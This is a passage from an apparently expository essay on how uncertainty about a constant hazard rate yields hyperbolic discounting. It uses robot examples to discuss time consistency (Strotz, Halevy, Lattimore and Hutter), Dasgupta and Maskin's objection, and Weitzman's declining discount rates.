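The average hazard rate falls because the fragile robots break down first, leaving a growing share of sturdy ones, while each robot's own hazard rate stays the same. For a single robot that doesn't know which kind it is, reaching step 50 is strong evidence that it is sturdy. A robot planning at step 0 can take this into account. If it is still running at step 50 to collect a reward, it will very probably be sturdy, so delaying that reward by another step would only slightly lower the robot's chance of collecting it.

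A robot's chance of surviving 100 steps is therefore about 45%. A planner that used the average rate of 0.0505 throughout would estimate the chance as e^(−5.05), or about 0.6%. It would value a reward of 5 after 100 steps at 0.03 instead of the correct 2.26, and would wrongly choose an immediate reward of 1 over it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* uses Bayes' rule to show that if the prior over the hazard rate is a gamma distribution, the belief after t steps of survival is also a gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β. The mean hazard is then α/(β+t), which can be read as breakdowns per step observed. The agent begins as if it had seen α breakdowns in β steps, and each step it survives adds one step and no breakdown. For example, an exponential prior with k = 0.1 is equivalent to having seen one breakdown in 10 steps, and after 90 steps of survival the belief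 is equivalent to having seen one in 100.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Said's *Hyperbolic discounting* gives the example of a deal that has lasted 80 months. Its hazard rate is probably low, so it will probably last until month 100 as well. If the prior over the hazard rate is exponential with a mean of 0.05 per month, a new deal has a 1/2 chance of surviving its first 20 months, but a deal that has lasted 80 months has a 5/6 chance of surviving the next 20.

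*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) describes an extreme case with only two kinds of promise, those that people always keep and those that they never keep. If 20% of promises are worthless, any delay reduces a reward's value by 20%. Further delay doesn't reduce it any more, because a promise that someone has kept for a while must be the kind that people always keep. If the agent also has a pure time preference, the discount function drops once and then declines exponentially, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

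### Other mixtures of exponentials

The falling rate does not depend on a particular prior. Let r(t) be the average hazard among survivors at time t. From the averaging formula,

r(t) = −d′(t)/d(t) = E[λ e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

where E stands for the average under the prior. Differentiating once more gives the square of the survivors' mean hazard minus the mean of its square, which is minus the variance:

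r′(t) = −Var(λ among survivors at t)

The average hazard falls as long as λ is uncertain, because the variance is positive unless every survivor has the same hazard. In the robot example, the initial variance is 0.0495², or about 0.00245, so the average hazard drops by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first step. By step 100, almost all the surviving robots have the same hazard, and the average has almost stopped falling.

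The discount rate cannot fall below the lowest hazard rate that the agent considers possible. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) restates Martin Weitzman's (1998) result that the discount rate declines steadily towards this minimum. In the paper's example, hazard rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are equally likely. The discount rate starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.0142 by t = 100 and 0.0101 by t = 500. After that, the agent discounts almost exactly like one that knew the hazard rate to be 0.01. With the exponential prior, the possible hazard rates reach down to zero, so the discount rate keeps falling towards zero.

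A prior whose lowest rate is above zero therefore can't produce a hyperbola at long delays. In the two-rate robot example, the survival probability at step 100 is 45%, and the hyperbola through that point has k = 0.012. The hyperbola gives 89% at step 10, where the true probability is 68%, and 8% at step 1,000, where the true probability is 18%. At step 5,000 it is too high again, giving 1.6% where the true probability is 0.3%.

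Only the exponential prior gives 1/(1+kt) at every delay, because the discount function is the Laplace transform of the prior and two different priors cannot have the same transform. But if an experiment measures a person's discounting at six or seven delays, with some noise, a hyperbola could easily fit choices that come from a different prior. Some discount functions do not come from any prior over constant rates. For example, the robot leased for between 1 and 10 steps has a hazard that rises until the lease runs out, and no mixture of constant hazards can produce a rising hazard.

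An agent may also be unsure of k, for example if it has heard conflicting estimates of how dangerous its environment is. Its discount function is then an average of hyperbolas, which Anchugina and colleagues analyse. If k is 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 with equal probability, the average is not a hyperbola, but at each delay a single k would give the same weight. This k starts near 0.02 and falls towards the harmonic mean of the three values, about 0.0164. All three values continue to matter at long delays, whereas with exponentials the lowest rate eventually outweighs the rest. An agent with an exponential prior therefore loses less by being somewhat wrong about k than by wrongly believing that it knows the rate.

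### A hazard that rises with age

Sozou's second premise, that the hazard is constant, is false for human mortality. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that the risk of death grows roughly exponentially with age. Halevy asks whether an agent whose risk of death rises this way can still have a falling average hazard.

In Halevy's model, each person has a fixed frailty θ, which they do not know, and their hazard at time t is θe^(bt), where b is the rate of ageing. The prior over θ is a gamma distribution. Ageing raises the hazard, while survival lowers the person's estimate of θ. The average hazard among survivors is

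r(t) = α e^(bt) / (β + (e^(bt) − 1)/b)

The discount rate starts at α/β and moves towards αb, falling if bβ is less than 1 and rising if bβ is more than 1. If bβ equals 1, the effects of learning and ageing cancel exactly, and the agent discounts exponentially although its true hazard is both unknown and rising.

With α = 1, β = 10 and no ageing, the discount curve is a hyperbola with k = 0.1. If ageing raises each person's hazard by 5% per step, the average hazard among survivors still falls, from 0.1 to 0.061 by step 20, but it levels off at 0.05. The two discount curves are similar at short delays, but ageing removes the hyperbola's long tail. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.003, compared with 0.091 without ageing. If ageing raises the hazard by 20% per step, the average hazard rises from 0.1 towards 0.2, and the agent is more impatient about distant delays than about near ones.

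Human death rates seem unlikely to meet the condition. Tannira and Bettencourt use a mortality curve whose age-dependent part grows at 9% a year, and they put the actual risk of death around age 65 at 1% to 1.6% a year. With a gamma prior and those figures, the average hazard of a 65-year-old would fall only if the standard deviation of frailty in that age group were at least 2.4 times its mean, which would mean that a small minority ran most of the risk. Halevy's argument is more convincing when the hazard is a broken promise, because promises don't age as bodies do. Halevy also mentions a model in which an animal faces an unknown constant hazard and its fertility declines with age. The animal's discounting becomes gentler at first and steeper again later in life.

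### A hazard that changes over time

An agent can learn about its future from having survived 100 steps only if its hazard stays the same. Suppose instead that each robot's hazard is redrawn before every step, either 0.1 or 0.001 with even odds. The average chance of surviving a step is then always 0.952, whatever has happened before, and the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.7%, compared with 45% when each robot keeps the same hazard. The agent is just as uncertain about its hazard at any given step, but it discounts exponentially.

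In an intermediate case, where the hazard has a 1% chance of being redrawn at each step, the robot's chance of surviving 100 steps also lies in between, at about 31%. Its average hazard falls at first and then levels off at about 0.006, because a sturdy robot may become fragile at any time. The chance of survival therefore depends on how long hazards last as well as how much they vary.

Discounting can become hyperbolic again if changes in the hazard rate are very persistent. Said describes a result by Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos (2009) about interest rates, which can also be read as hazard rates. The present rate is known, but it changes at random in proportion to its own size, so it may fall close to zero and stay there for a long time. The discount function is close to exponential in the near future, since the rate will not have moved far, and approaches a hyperbolic form in the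 distant future. The agent in this model is uncertain about future rates, while Sozou's agent is uncertain about the present rate.

Fedus and colleagues mention another difficulty, that the hazard may depend on the agent's policy. A robot that has survived for 100 steps by avoiding the stairs has learned little about how dangerous they are. If it switches to a route that uses the stairs, it has to go back to something like its original prior over the hazard rate.

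### Attitudes to risk and waiting

If an agent is not risk-neutral, its discount curve depends on its attitudes toward the risk of losing the reward and toward uncertainty about the hazard rate.

Suppose that an agent maximises the expected square root of a single reward. With an exponential prior and k = 0.1, a reward of 100 after 10 steps has a 50% chance of arriving, so its expected square root is 5, the same as for a certain reward of 25. The agent therefore discounts the reward to a quarter of its value, whereas a risk-neutral agent would discount it to half. At every delay, the agent's discount factor is the square of the survival probability, or 1/(1+kt)². Its discount rate is twice the risk-neutral agent's, but still falls with delay. A risk-neutral agent with a gamma prior of α = 2 and β = 1/k would have the same discount curve, so choices between delayed rewards are not enough to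 distinguish a risk-averse agent from one that expects a higher hazard rate.

An agent may instead dislike being unsure which hazard it faces, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One way to model this is to average the logarithms of the survival probabilities instead of the probabilities. The logarithm of e^(−λt) is −λt, so the average is minus the mean hazard times t. The discount function is therefore exponential at the mean hazard, however uncertain the agent is about λ. In the robot example, this agent gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.6%, the figure that was a mistake for the risk-neutral planner.

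Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, point out that risk aversion can cause discounting even if the reward is sure to arrive. Twenty dollars may be worth more or less to a person in a year, depending on whether they have fallen ill or into debt, and a risk-averse person values that uncertain benefit below its average. Tannira and Bettencourt calculate that, for a reward that grows at random, risk aversion lowers the effective growth rate by ησ²/2, where η measures risk aversion and σ is the volatility of the reward. With η = 2 and a volatility of 20% a year, the growth rate falls by 4 percentage points a year, as it would with a known hazard of 0.04.

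Neither this reduction nor a constant pure time preference shrinks with delay. Halevy shows that an agent's overall discount rate is the sum of its rate of pure time preference and its hazard rate, so if Sozou's agent also has a constant time preference ρ, its overall rate is ρ + k/(1+kt). This rate still falls as the delay grows, but never below ρ. With k = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.0017, about a fiftieth of its weight under the hyperbola alone.

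## Whether an agent with an unknown hazard rate reverses its preferences

Suppose a hospital robot has an exponential prior over its hazard rate, with a mean of k = 0.1 per day, so it discounts hyperbolically on day 0. That day, it can choose between a reward of 100 on day 30 and a reward of 108 on day 31. It weights those dates by 1/4 and 1/4.1, so the rewards are worth 25 and 26.3, and it prefers the 108. Hyperbolic discounters are often said to switch to the smaller reward as it gets near. Whether this robot switches depends on what it believes about its hazard rate on day 30.

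### Strotz's theorem

Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who makes the best plan for the future will still want to follow it later, if everything turns out as expected. He assumed that the weight of a future pleasure depends only on how far away it is, in which case the person is sure to keep to the plan only if they discount exponentially.

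Strotz proved that only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals for someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, and a choice between two rewards shows why. Suppose one reward is t days away and another is t+1 days away, and let d(t) be the weight the agent gives a reward t days away. Today the later reward has d(t+1)/d(t) of the earlier one's weight. After t days, the rewards are zero days and one day away, and the fraction is d(1). If the two fractions differ, we can choose the sizes of the rewards so that the agent prefers the later one at one time and the earlier one at the other. To rule this out, the fraction has to equal d(1) at every delay, so d(t+1) = d(1) · d(t) and therefore d(t) = d(1)^t. Conversely, if discounting is exponential, each passing day multiplies the weight of every future date by the same number, so no ranking changes.

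With k = 0.1, the fraction for days 30 and 31 is 0.976 on day 0. If the robot applied the same hyperbola again on day 30, as though it had just started work, the fraction would be 0.909. The 108 would then be worth 98.2, and the robot would take the 100. If it restarted the hyperbola every day, its preference would reverse on day 28, when the rewards are two and three days away and worth 83.3 and 83.1.

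Such a robot is easy to exploit. On day 0 it would pay a fee of 1 to swap a claim to the 100 for a claim to the 108, since the swap is worth 1.3 to it. On day 30 it would pay another 1 to swap back, leaving it with its original claim and 2 less in cash.

Strotz describes two sensible responses for a person who foresees switching. One is to precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. He suggests this is why people join Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest. The other is to choose the best plan among those the person would actually follow. A robot that foresaw its own switch would give up as much as 1.3 on day 0 to prevent it.

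The theorem depends on the assumption that the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is. Strotz contrasts this with weights that depend on the calendar date. If someone looks forward to drinking champagne next September 26 because it is their birthday, the weight they give to that date has no reason to change as it approaches. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, points out that the economic literature on hyperbolic discounting similarly assumes that the decision maker uses the same function in every period to evaluate the payments from then on, and the inconsistency follows from that assumption.

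### Updating on survival

The robot's weights are probabilities of still running on particular dates, so it has no reason to start its hyperbola again each morning. If it has survived s days, its probability of surviving another t days is

d(s+t)/d(s)

because reaching day s+t requires reaching day s first. For the hyperbola, this is

(1+ks)/(1+ks+kt) = 1/(1+k′t), where k′ = k/(1+ks)

The curve is again a hyperbola, but with a smaller k. After 30 days, k′ is 0.1/4 = 0.025, which is also the robot's new average hazard. One more day of delay now reduces a reward's weight to 1/1.025, so on day 30 the robot values the 108 at 105.4 and still prefers it to the 100.

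The robot also keeps the same preference on the days in between. On day 20, for example, the two rewards are worth 75 and 79. Updating divides the weights of both dates by d(s), so the later reward is always worth 5.4% more than the earlier one. The robot therefore gains nothing from precommitment, and no trader can profit by offering it swaps.

Yet on day 0, the same robot would take 100 immediately over 108 the next day, because the 108 would be worth only 98.2. It requires 10% more to wait from day 0 to day 1, but only 2.5% more to wait from day 30 to day 31. The robot would not change its mind on day 30, although an observer who offered it both choices on day 0 would see diminishing impatience and might predict that it would.

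The robot's ranking also stays the same if it doesn't receive news every day. Suppose the hazard threatens the reward instead of the robot, for instance because the person who promised it may forget, and the robot hears nothing until the reward is due. Its weights for days 30 and 31 then stay at 1/4 and 1/4.1 throughout the wait. If the 100 is available on day 30, the robot learns that the promise has lasted 30 days, and updates as before.

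### Discount functions that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general condition that covers both Strotz's theorem and the updating robot. They let an agent use a different list of weights at each age and show that it never changes its plans in any environment exactly when the weights at each later age are the original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by one positive number.

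The condition is sufficient because multiplying all weights by the same number does not change which policy is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio of the weights on two dates changes between the two ages, the agent's choice between some pair of rewards on those dates will change too. The updating robot meets the condition, with 1/d(s) as the multiplier after s days. If the weights must also depend on distance alone, only exponential discounting meets it, as Strotz found.

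Lattimore and Hutter show how harmful inconsistency can be with an agent that, at every step, gives equal weight to the present step and the next one and none to anything later. It can collect 1/2 immediately, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two steps and so on. The agent always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values waiting zero, one, two and three steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so it waits two steps and collects 3/4.

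An agent that knows it has only two steps to live also ignores everything after the next step, but it collects 2/3 at its last opportunity. Its weights are tied to fixed dates, while the cut-off of the agent that waits forever moves forward at every step. In terms of survival, the agent that waits forever always believes that exactly two steps remain, even though it has already outlived this prediction many times. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have discount weights of this kind, although serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that if the weights are close to consistent, the loss from changing plans is small, so rounding errors in a discount factor do little harm.

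The updating robot's horizon grows as it ages. On day 0 it gives half weight to a reward 10 days away, on day 30 to one 40 days away, and on day 365 to one 375 days away. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another time-consistent discount function whose effective horizon grows with age and recommends it for artificial agents. An agent can thus become more patient throughout its life without reversing its preferences.

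### Halevy's theorem on time consistency

Halevy proves a version of Strotz's result for agents with uncertain lifetimes. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to update its chance of survival keeps its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential. This holds for any hazard, whether constant, rising or falling.

Like Strotz, Halevy has the agent divide up a fixed stock. Suppose a robot has 110 units of fuel to use over at most three days, may break down for good after any of them, and values each day's use at the logarithm of the amount. It has no pure time preference, and its chances of being in service on the three days are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Because its values are logarithmic, the best plan divides the fuel in proportion to these chances, which gives 60, 30 and 20 units. If the robot survives the first day, it has 50 units left. Its chances for the two remaining days are now 1 and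 (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so the best division is still 30 and 20.

Now suppose the robot is certain to last all three days but cares less about later days, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for delays of zero, one and two days. It also plans to use 60, 30 and 20 units. On the second day, however, it gives the remaining days weights of 1 and 1/2, so it uses 33 units and leaves 17 for the last day.

Halevy proves the theorem by comparing the weight the agent gives a future date s on day 0 with the weight it gives s on day t. On day 0 the weight is S(s) · f(s), where S is the survival function and f is the pure time preference for a given delay. On day t it is S(s)/S(t) · f(s−t). Dividing by S(t) scales the weight of every date equally, so it doesn't affect how the agent divides its stock. The plan therefore stays the same only if f(s−t) is proportional to f(s), which is Strotz's condition applied to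 f alone.

### Halevy's theorem on diminishing impatience

Halevy's other theorem states when an agent that keeps its plans will show diminishing impatience. If the agent's rate of pure time preference is ρ and its hazard rate at time x is r(x), then the factor by which a reward must grow to make up for a delay from t to t+τ is

exp(ρτ + ∫ r(x) dx), with the integral running from t to t+τ

If we move both dates slightly later, the interval loses a little time at its start, with hazard r(t), and gains a little at its end, with hazard r(t+τ). The factor therefore falls if and only if r(t+τ) is less than r(t). This holds at every date and delay only if the hazard is decreasing.

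Together, the two theorems separate diminishing impatience from a change of plan, which psychologists and economists often treat as one observation. Someone who wants 10% more to wait a day now, but only 2.5% more to wait a day next month, may be planning well around a falling hazard. Halevy notes that every experiment he knew of had asked its questions at a single point in time. Such experiments can establish diminishing impatience, but detecting a change of plan requires asking the same person about the same two dates again later.

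### Ageing agents that learn their own frailty

Halevy extends the theorem on time consistency to his frailty model, showing that an agent still keeps its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever happens to its hazard. An ageing agent therefore doesn't abandon its plans merely because its body becomes more likely to fail.

Suppose ageing raises each robot's hazard by 5% per day, and the prior over frailty is exponential with a mean of 0.1. On day 0, the robot prefers 100 immediately to 108 the next day, because the 108 is worth only 98.0. It also prefers, on day 0, 108 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, and it still does when day 30 comes, because the 108 is then worth 102.1. Its estimated hazard has fallen by almost half by day 30, even though ageing has more than quadrupled the hazard for any given frailty.

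If ageing raises the hazard by 20% per day, the robot shows the opposite pattern. Offered 100 now or 113 tomorrow, it waits, since the 113 is worth 101.7. Offered 100 on day 30 or 113 on day 31, it chooses the 100. It makes the same choice when day 30 arrives, because the 113 is then worth 92.6. The robot is more impatient about later rewards, but its preferences don't reverse.

Halevy finds some support for the learning part of the model in surveys on life expectancy. Compared with life tables, people estimate their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately but overestimate their chance of surviving from that age to an older one. Someone who expects to learn that they are sturdy would answer this way. But general optimism about extreme old age would produce the same answers, so the surveys are weak evidence for learning.

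### Uncertainty about the discount rate itself

An average of exponential curves can also come from a planner that is unsure how much less it ought to care about later rewards and averages over the possible rates of pure time preference. With an exponential distribution over rates, the discount function is again a hyperbola. The planner's discount function on day 0 is the same as for an unknown hazard, but its later behaviour is different.

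Halevy reports that Omar Azfar's 1999 article *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* covers both situations. Azfar adds an exponential pure time preference to Sozou's model and finds that the agent's discount rate falls with delay but its choices remain consistent. He also notes that choices are inconsistent in Martin Weitzman's analysis, where the discount rate is constant but unknown.

A robot that survives 30 days lowers its estimate of its hazard rate, but a planner that thinks the right rate of time preference might be 0.3 per day learns nothing about that rate in 30 days, because a high rate doesn't cause anything to fail. On day 30 it has the same distribution over rates as on day 0, so if it discounts from the present, it uses the same hyperbola. With a mean rate of 0.1, it values the 108 at 98.2 and takes the 100.

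The same problem arises when a committee averages the discount weights of its members. Impatient members don't leave the committee as time passes, so their views count as much on day 30 as on day 0.

### Dasgupta and Maskin's objection

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that economists and biologists have used "hyperbolic discounting" for two different comparisons. The first is between separate choices made on the same day, such as one between 100 today and 108 tomorrow and another between 100 on day 30 and 108 on day 31. The second is within one problem over time, where the agent first plans to take the 108 and later takes the 100. They say that Sozou's model explains only the first, and that it "predicts just the opposite" of what people do in the second.

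Dasgupta and Maskin's main example, taken from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, is a tax return. In February most people would rather spend seven hours on it on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. The hazard here is the chance that the task disappears, for example because Congress repeals the tax or a relative who is an accountant offers to help. Dasgupta and Maskin reason that if the task is still there in late March, the estimated hazard has fallen, so the person should discount the future less and be even more determined not to postpone the work.

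Suppose that on February 1 the prior over the hazard rate is exponential with k = 0.02 per day. Seven hours of the task on April 1, 59 days away, count as 7/2.18 = 3.21 hours, and eight hours on April 15, 73 days away, count as 8/2.46 = 3.25. The person prefers April 1 because postponing is 1.3% worse. On April 1, after updating on having survived until then, the person counts the options as 7 and 7.09 hours, so postponing is still 1.3% worse. A person who applied the original hyperbola again on April 1 would count the eight hours as 6.25 and postpone.

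Dasgupta and Maskin are therefore right that Sozou's agent does not reverse its preference in the tax example, but their claim that his model predicts the opposite is too strong. The agent's preference for April 1 grows in absolute terms, from 0.04 to 0.09 hours, only because the weights on both dates have grown in the same proportion. Dasgupta and Maskin also point out that a person who knows the hazard will fall over time would not change their ranking between February and March. An unknown constant hazard gives the same survival function as a known hazard of k/(1+kt), so it must lead to the same choices.

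An agent can reverse its preferences in the opposite direction if it updates its hazard estimate but does not plan for those updates. Suppose that the robot always discounts exponentially at its current average hazard. On day 0 this is 0.1, so it multiplies a reward's value by e^(−0.1) = 0.905 for each day of delay and prefers 100 on day 30 to 108 on day 31. By day 3 its average hazard has fallen to 0.077, and it prefers the 108. The robot becomes more patient than it planned to be because its original plan mistakenly treated an uncertain hazard as known.

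### Rewards that may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin propose a different source of reversals, in which the hazard is known and constant but a reward may arrive earlier than expected. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Blackberries give more calories and probably ripen later, though either kind of fruit may ripen early. Crows may eat all the fruit while the blackbird waits.

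Suppose crows come at a rate of 0.05 per day. The raspberries are worth 100 and will probably ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 125 and will probably ripen on day 20. As seen from day 0, each bush also has a 4% chance of ripening on each day before its probable date. The table gives the expected value of each bush if nothing has ripened and no crows have come so far.

| Day | Chance that raspberries still ripen early | Chance that blackberries still ripen early | Value of raspberries | Value of blackberries |
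|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 8 | 12% | 71% | 91.0 | 86.5 |

The bird starts at the blackberry bush and switches to the raspberries soon after day 5. Each day of waiting brings both dates closer, which raises the value of both bushes by the same proportion. But it also removes a day on which the fruit could have ripened early. When the two bushes are worth the same, losing that chance lowers the value of the blackberries more, because they have more calories. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that once the smaller reward has become the better one, it remains better until its expected date.

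The result depends on how the chances of early arrival are spread over time. If the raspberries were the only option that could arrive early during some period, and they did not, the wait would make them less attractive instead. Dasgupta and Maskin show that reversals still occur under fairly general conditions, though they accept that some species may face problems that don't meet those conditions.

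In both this model and Sozou's, the agent learns from having waited. The wait is good news about the hazard in Sozou's model but bad news for the blackbird, because the fruit has not ripened early. The agent sticks to its best plan in both cases. On day 0 the blackbird can already work out that it should watch the blackberries and move if nothing has ripened by day 6, so it would not benefit from removing its option to switch.

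To explain actual inconsistency, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that evolution gives animals urges suited to the typical chances that a reward will arrive early, and that an animal can't observe the chances in a particular case. If a reward can arrive only at a fixed time, as in many laboratory experiments, the urge to switch is a mistake. The animal may then learn to restrict its own later choices, which they think fits what experimenters have seen in pigeons. Like a robot that uses its day-0 hyperbola on day 30, the animal is inconsistent because it applies a rule outside the circumstances for which the rule was right.

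### When a plan survives and when it does not

In most of the examples above, the agent faces one hazard for its whole life, so it becomes steadily more patient. After a year, it barely discounts even between today and tomorrow. An agent can remain impatient about near rewards at any age if each promise it receives has its own hazard. Suppose that many different people make promises to the robot, and that it has learned nothing about a new person's reliability from the others. On day 30, it would still wait for the 108 that someone promised it on day 0, because that promise has lasted 30 days. But if a stranger offers it 100 today or 108 tomorrow, it takes the 100. Its impatience diminishes with delay for each new offer, but it never breaks a plan.

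The hazard may also change while the agent is waiting. Suppose a new owner takes over the hospital on day 30, and the robot's hazard for the following day is a fresh draw from the original prior. If the robot knows this on day 0, the 108 is worth 108 × 0.25 × 0.909 = 24.5, so it plans to take the 100 and does. If the change comes as a surprise, it plans to take the 108 and switches on day 30. This switch is a reasonable response to news, and the robot would not have wanted to prevent it.

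An agent that does not track elapsed time cannot justify a reversal in this way. It may have lost its memory of the past 30 days, or its designer may have given it a stationary policy. Moghimi and colleagues criticise the learning method of Fedus and colleagues for using a stationary policy, since the best policy under hyperbolic discounting changes with time.

The table applies these cases to the choice between 100 on day 30 and 108 on day 31, with k = 0.1 on day 0. The fourth column shows which the agent would choose on day 30 if a stranger offered it 100 that day or 108 the next.

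| Case | Preference on day 0 | Choice on day 30 | Stranger's offer on day 30 | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard for life, agent updates on survival | 108 | 108 (worth 105.4) | 108 | None |
| Separate hazard for each promise, agent updates on each | 108 | 108 (worth 105.4) | 100 | None |
| New hazard from day 30, agent expects it | 100 | 100 (108 worth 98.2) | 100 | None |
| New hazard from day 30, agent does not expect it | 108 | 100 (108 worth 98.2) | 100 | Yes, because of news |
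| One hazard for life, agent updates but always plans with its current average hazard | 100 | 108 (worth 105.3) | 108 | Yes, towards patience |
| One hazard for life, agent does not track elapsed time | 108 | 100 (108 valued at 98.2) | 100 | Yes, towards impatience |

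## How much an unlikely long lifetime counts

The longer a robot with an exponential prior over its hazard rate survives, the more patient it becomes and the longer it expects to last. If the prior has a mean of 0.1 per step, the robot has a 50% chance of surviving its first 10 steps. But its expected lifetime is infinite from the start, because the prior gives a little probability to extremely low hazard rates.

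### Expected lifetime under a hazard prior

An agent's expected lifetime is the probability that it is still running at each moment, added up over all moments. For a known hazard rate λ, the integral of e^(−λt) is 1/λ. For an exponential prior with mean k, the sum up to time T is

∫₀ᵀ 1/(1+kt) dt = (1/k) ln(1+kT)

The logarithm grows slowly but has no limit. With k = 0.1, the first 100 steps contribute 24 steps of expected life, the first 1,000 contribute 46 and the first million 115. Adding up the weights step by step gives a larger total, because the curve falls during each step. An undiscounted agent that earns 1 per step therefore has an infinite expected return. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) excludes the hyperbola because its algorithm needs a finite mean episode length.

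Averaging 1/λ over the prior also gives the expected lifetime, and shows why it is infinite. With k = 0.1, hazard rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 have a probability of only 0.9%, but they add 23 steps to the average because the lifetimes they imply are so long. Rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 are a tenth as likely but imply lifetimes ten times as long, so they also add 23 steps, as does each further tenfold range toward zero.

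For a gamma prior with shape α and rate β, the integral of (1 + t/β)^(−α) is

β/(α−1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

The condition on α limits how much probability the prior puts on hazards near zero. The gamma density there is proportional to λ^(α−1), so it vanishes at zero only if α is above 1. The uniform prior rules out high hazards completely, but its density at zero is positive, so it also gives an infinite expected lifetime.

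After s steps of survival, the agent's belief is a gamma distribution with β + s in place of β, so its expected remaining lifetime is

(β+s)/(α−1)

Each step survived adds 1/(α−1) steps to this expectation. Once s is much larger than β, the agent expects its remaining lifetime to be about 1/(α−1) times as long as it has already survived. The table compares five beliefs with the same mean hazard of 0.1.

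| Hazard prior | Median lifetime | Expected lifetime | Expected remaining lifetime after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Gamma, α = 2, β = 20 | 8.3 | 20 | 120 |
| Gamma, α = 1.1, β = 11 | 9.7 | 110 | 1,110 |
| Gamma, α = 1.01, β = 10.1 | 10.0 | 1,010 | 11,010 |
| Exponential | 10 | infinite | infinite |

The last three priors would be hard to tell apart in practice, because they give the agent a 7.9%, 9.0% and 9.1% chance of lasting 100 steps. The median lifetime is nearly the same under all three, but the expected lifetime ranges from 110 steps to infinity.

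### A 1% chance of a low hazard

A prior with only two possible rates shows the same effect without any infinity. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its hazard rate is 0.1, which means a mean lifetime of 10 steps, and gives the remaining 1% to a rate of 0.0001, which means 10,000 steps. Its expected lifetime is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 9.9 + 100 ≈ 110 steps

The unlikely hypothesis accounts for 91% of the total, although the robot has a 50% chance of breaking down within about 7 steps. If the robot survives, the hypothesis becomes likely.

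| Step | Chance of getting this far | Credence in the low hazard | Expected remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 110 |
| 10 | 37% | 2.7% | 277 |
| 46 | 2% | 50% | about 5,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 99.5% | about 9,950 |

A constant hazard with the same mean lifetime of 110 steps would give a reward 10 steps away a weight of 0.91, but the robot's actual chance of collecting it is 0.37. For a reward 1,000 steps away, the constant hazard would give a weight of 0.0001, but the correct weight is 0.009, about 80 times as large.

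### Weitzman's lowest possible interest rate

Economists have a similar argument about interest rates. The standard way to value a payoff in the distant future, such as avoided damage from global warming, is to ask how much money one would have to invest today to have the same amount by then. But nobody knows what investments will earn in a century, since that depends on technological progress, the state of the environment and much else. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, therefore considers several scenarios, each with its own interest rate and probability, and averages their discount factors instead of their rates.

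*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) gives an example in which the discount rate is either 1% or 7% with equal probability. Over 100 years the two discount factors are 0.368 and 0.0009. Their average is 0.184, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give 0.018, a tenth as much. Over 400 years the equivalent constant rate is 1.2%. At long delays the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, much as the high-hazard case contributes almost nothing to the robot's chance of reaching step 100.

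Weitzman's conclusion is about the trade-off between two distant dates, such as years 300 and 400. If we know that the rate will be 4% for the next 50 years, everything after that still loses 86% of its value before the uncertainty begins to matter. The conclusion also requires the rates to differ between scenarios permanently, or at least for a very long time. If each scenario's rate slowly returned to a common average, Weitzman's result would hold for future centuries but fail for future millennia.

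In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman averages over opinions instead of scenarios. He asked economists which rate to use for climate projects and received 2,160 replies. The spread of these replies makes the effective rate decline over time, even if every economist believes in a constant one. Freeman and Groom fit a gamma distribution with α = 2.54 and β = 63.08 to the positive replies, which gives an effective rate of 4.0% for a payoff in one year, 2.4% for one in 100 years and 1.3% for one in 400. A dollar a year forever is then worth β/(α−1), or about $41, compared with $25 at a constant 4%.

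Freeman and Groom object that the economists' replies could be either ethical views or forecasts of interest rates. If they are ethical views, more replies would not reduce the disagreement, and Weitzman's average may be defensible. If they are forecasts, their errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty about the true rate is much smaller than the spread of the replies. Even if the 2,160 replies contain only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Similarly, if a hospital asks a dozen engineers for a robot's breakdown rate, using the spread of their estimates as the hazard prior would probably exaggerate the chance of a very long life.

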